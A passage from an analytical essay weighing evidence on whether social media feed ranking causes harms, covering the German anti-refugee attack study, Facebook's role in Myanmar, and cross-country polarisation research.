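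When posts about refugees increased nationally, attacks increased more in places with more users of the page. In a place with one standard deviation more users, the difference in attacks between a week with few such posts and a week with many was larger by about 35% of the average attack rate.

Müller and Schwarz adjusted for the AfD's share of the vote, since places with many AfD supporters may be more dangerous for refugees regardless of Facebook. This changed their results little. Posts on the same page about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks. Their main evidence, though, comes from 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a given week, and from eight major Facebook outages across Germany. The extra attacks in heavy-use places disappeared during both kinds of outage, which should not have happened if attacks and posts merely rose together because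 of the news.

This approach is clever, but attacks are rare. With 3,335 incidents spread over 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks, 313 typical municipality-weeks would contain about two. The result for internet outages therefore depends on whether a handful of attacks happened. Müller and Schwarz checked for luck by randomly assigning made-up outages 500 times, and 97% of these sets gave a weaker result. For the Facebook failures the figure was 95%, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be dismissed. Attacks were also about 40% lower in weeks with a Facebook failure, a suspiciously large weekly drop given that such failures usually last hours.

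Press criticism in 2018 concentrated instead on how an earlier draft measured general Facebook use. The draft counted local users of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) relayed the analyst Ben Thompson's doubts about this method, and Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) joked that the study might equally show that eating Nutella leads to violence. One of the researchers told Euronews (2018) that they would have used local figures for Facebook use if any had existed.

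The Nutella measure was meant to find Facebook users who weren't selected for their politics, which the joke misses. A better objection is that the researchers could locate only about five Nutella users in the average municipality, and about eight users of the AfD page. The 2019 version relied mainly on the AfD page and got similar results with Nutella.

Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook can carry existing hatred to people who then act on it, not that it creates hatred. Their study gives some support to that claim, but it provides almost no evidence about ranking, because an outage removes the page, the comments and the private messages along with the algorithm. A chronological Facebook might have carried the same posts to the same people.

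### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission estimated that at least 10,000 had died and called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide. In its 2018 report, the mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where most users treated Facebook as the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not measure how much violence the posts had caused, but said this should be independently examined. It regretted that Facebook had not provided figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

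In its 2022 report *The Social Atrocity*, Amnesty International concluded that Meta had substantially contributed to abuses against the Rohingya and that its algorithms had actively promoted hatred of them. Facebook could have contributed in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Facebook's role | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hosting | UN investigators later linked a covert network of Facebook pages to the military and found more than 10,000 hateful posts on it from the second half of 2017 |
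| Moderation | Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts |
| Recommendation | In 2020 Facebook found that over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from its "up next" suggestions |
| Ranking of the main feed | General warnings in internal papers that features such as virality and optimising for engagement help hate speech to flourish |

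The finding about Wirathu's video is the best evidence of algorithmic promotion, because it shows that most viewers hadn't looked for the video. But Facebook made this finding three years after the massacres, and it covers only one video by a man the company had already banned. The general warnings don't describe what people in Myanmar saw in 2017, and no outsider has compared their feeds with chronological ones. The ranking change of January 2018 came after the worst of the killing, so the change can't have contributed to it.

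The accounts and pages connected to Myanmar's military that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers, so the army would have had a large audience even with a chronological feed. Ranking may well have spread hateful posts beyond those followers, but poor moderation is enough to explain why the posts stayed up.

Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. After Amnesty's report, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable, and pointed to its ban on the military and its investment in Burmese-speaking reviewers and technology. These replies are more about how Meta moderates posts than how it ranks them. Meta had earlier refused a request from Rohingya refugees to pay for a $1 million education project, saying it doesn't directly engage in philanthropy.

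*When Facebook Is the Internet* tested whether access to Facebook increased ethnic conflict across Myanmar, using mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access. Places with coverage did not have more ethnic conflict or more intense conflict. The Rohingya crisis was a possible exception, but the evidence was only suggestive. Coverage is a rough measure, and the main perpetrators were soldiers under orders, who could attack a village whether or not its neighbours had a signal. Propaganda could still have made the public accept the campaign, an effect that a count of violent incidents would miss.

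### Polarisation over decades

If social media were the main cause of polarisation, polarisation should have risen wherever people adopted social media, and risen fastest among its heaviest users. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested both predictions.

"Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization" compares four decades of surveys from twelve rich democracies. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden, although all twelve had taken up the internet. The American surveys start in 1978 and show that the rise there began well before Facebook existed.

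In a 2017 study of Americans, the same economists combined nine measures of polarisation into an index. The index rose more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group was much less likely to use the internet or social media. Eight of the nine measures showed the same pattern.

The age comparison is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that people become polarised by what they read in their own feeds. If social media directly added 3 points to each user's hostility, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old used it (invented figures), the young would gain 2.4 points on average and the old 0.6. For the old to show the larger rise, something else must have added over 1.8 points more to their hostility than to that of the young. Partisan cable television, which has an older audience, may be one cause.

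The comparison is weaker against Clementson's argument. If politicians learn from ranking to attack each other, a retired person who has never opened Facebook will still see the attacks on the evening news. The country comparison also applies to this argument, because German and Swedish politicians use Facebook too. But it doesn't rule out that platforms do more damage in a country with two hostile parties and partisan television. Several of the countries also had few surveys, and these stop too early to cover the rise of TikTok or the changes at X.

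### How closely each harm is tied to ranking

A useful test is whether a harm would remain if every platform switched to a chronological feed. The table lists the harms by how strongly the evidence ties them to ranking, strongest first.

| Harm | Evidence that ranking contributes |
|---|---|
| More anger and hostility in people's feeds | Direct: audits compared the ranked feed with a chronological one for the same users |
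| Colder feelings towards the other party | Direct but small: moving hostile posts up or down changed people's answers |
| Angrier posting by users and parties | Partial: likes train people to express outrage, and ranking affects who gets the likes |
| Anxiety and poorer mental health | Weak for ranking: quitting helps, but Facebook seems to have harmed students before it had a feed |
| Attacks on minorities | Very weak for ranking: outages remove the whole platform, and the Myanmar evidence is mostly about hosting and moderation |
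| Decades of national polarisation | Weakest: much of it came before social media, and it fell in some countries that use the same platforms |

The gravest harms are near the bottom of the list partly because researchers can't study massacres by experiment. Their position therefore reflects how hard they are to study as well as how likely it is that the ranking of posts caused them. The order of the list still matters for choosing remedies. Ranking posts in a way that promotes less hostility might help with the first three harms. In Myanmar in 2017, more reviewers who could read Burmese would have helped however posts were ranked.
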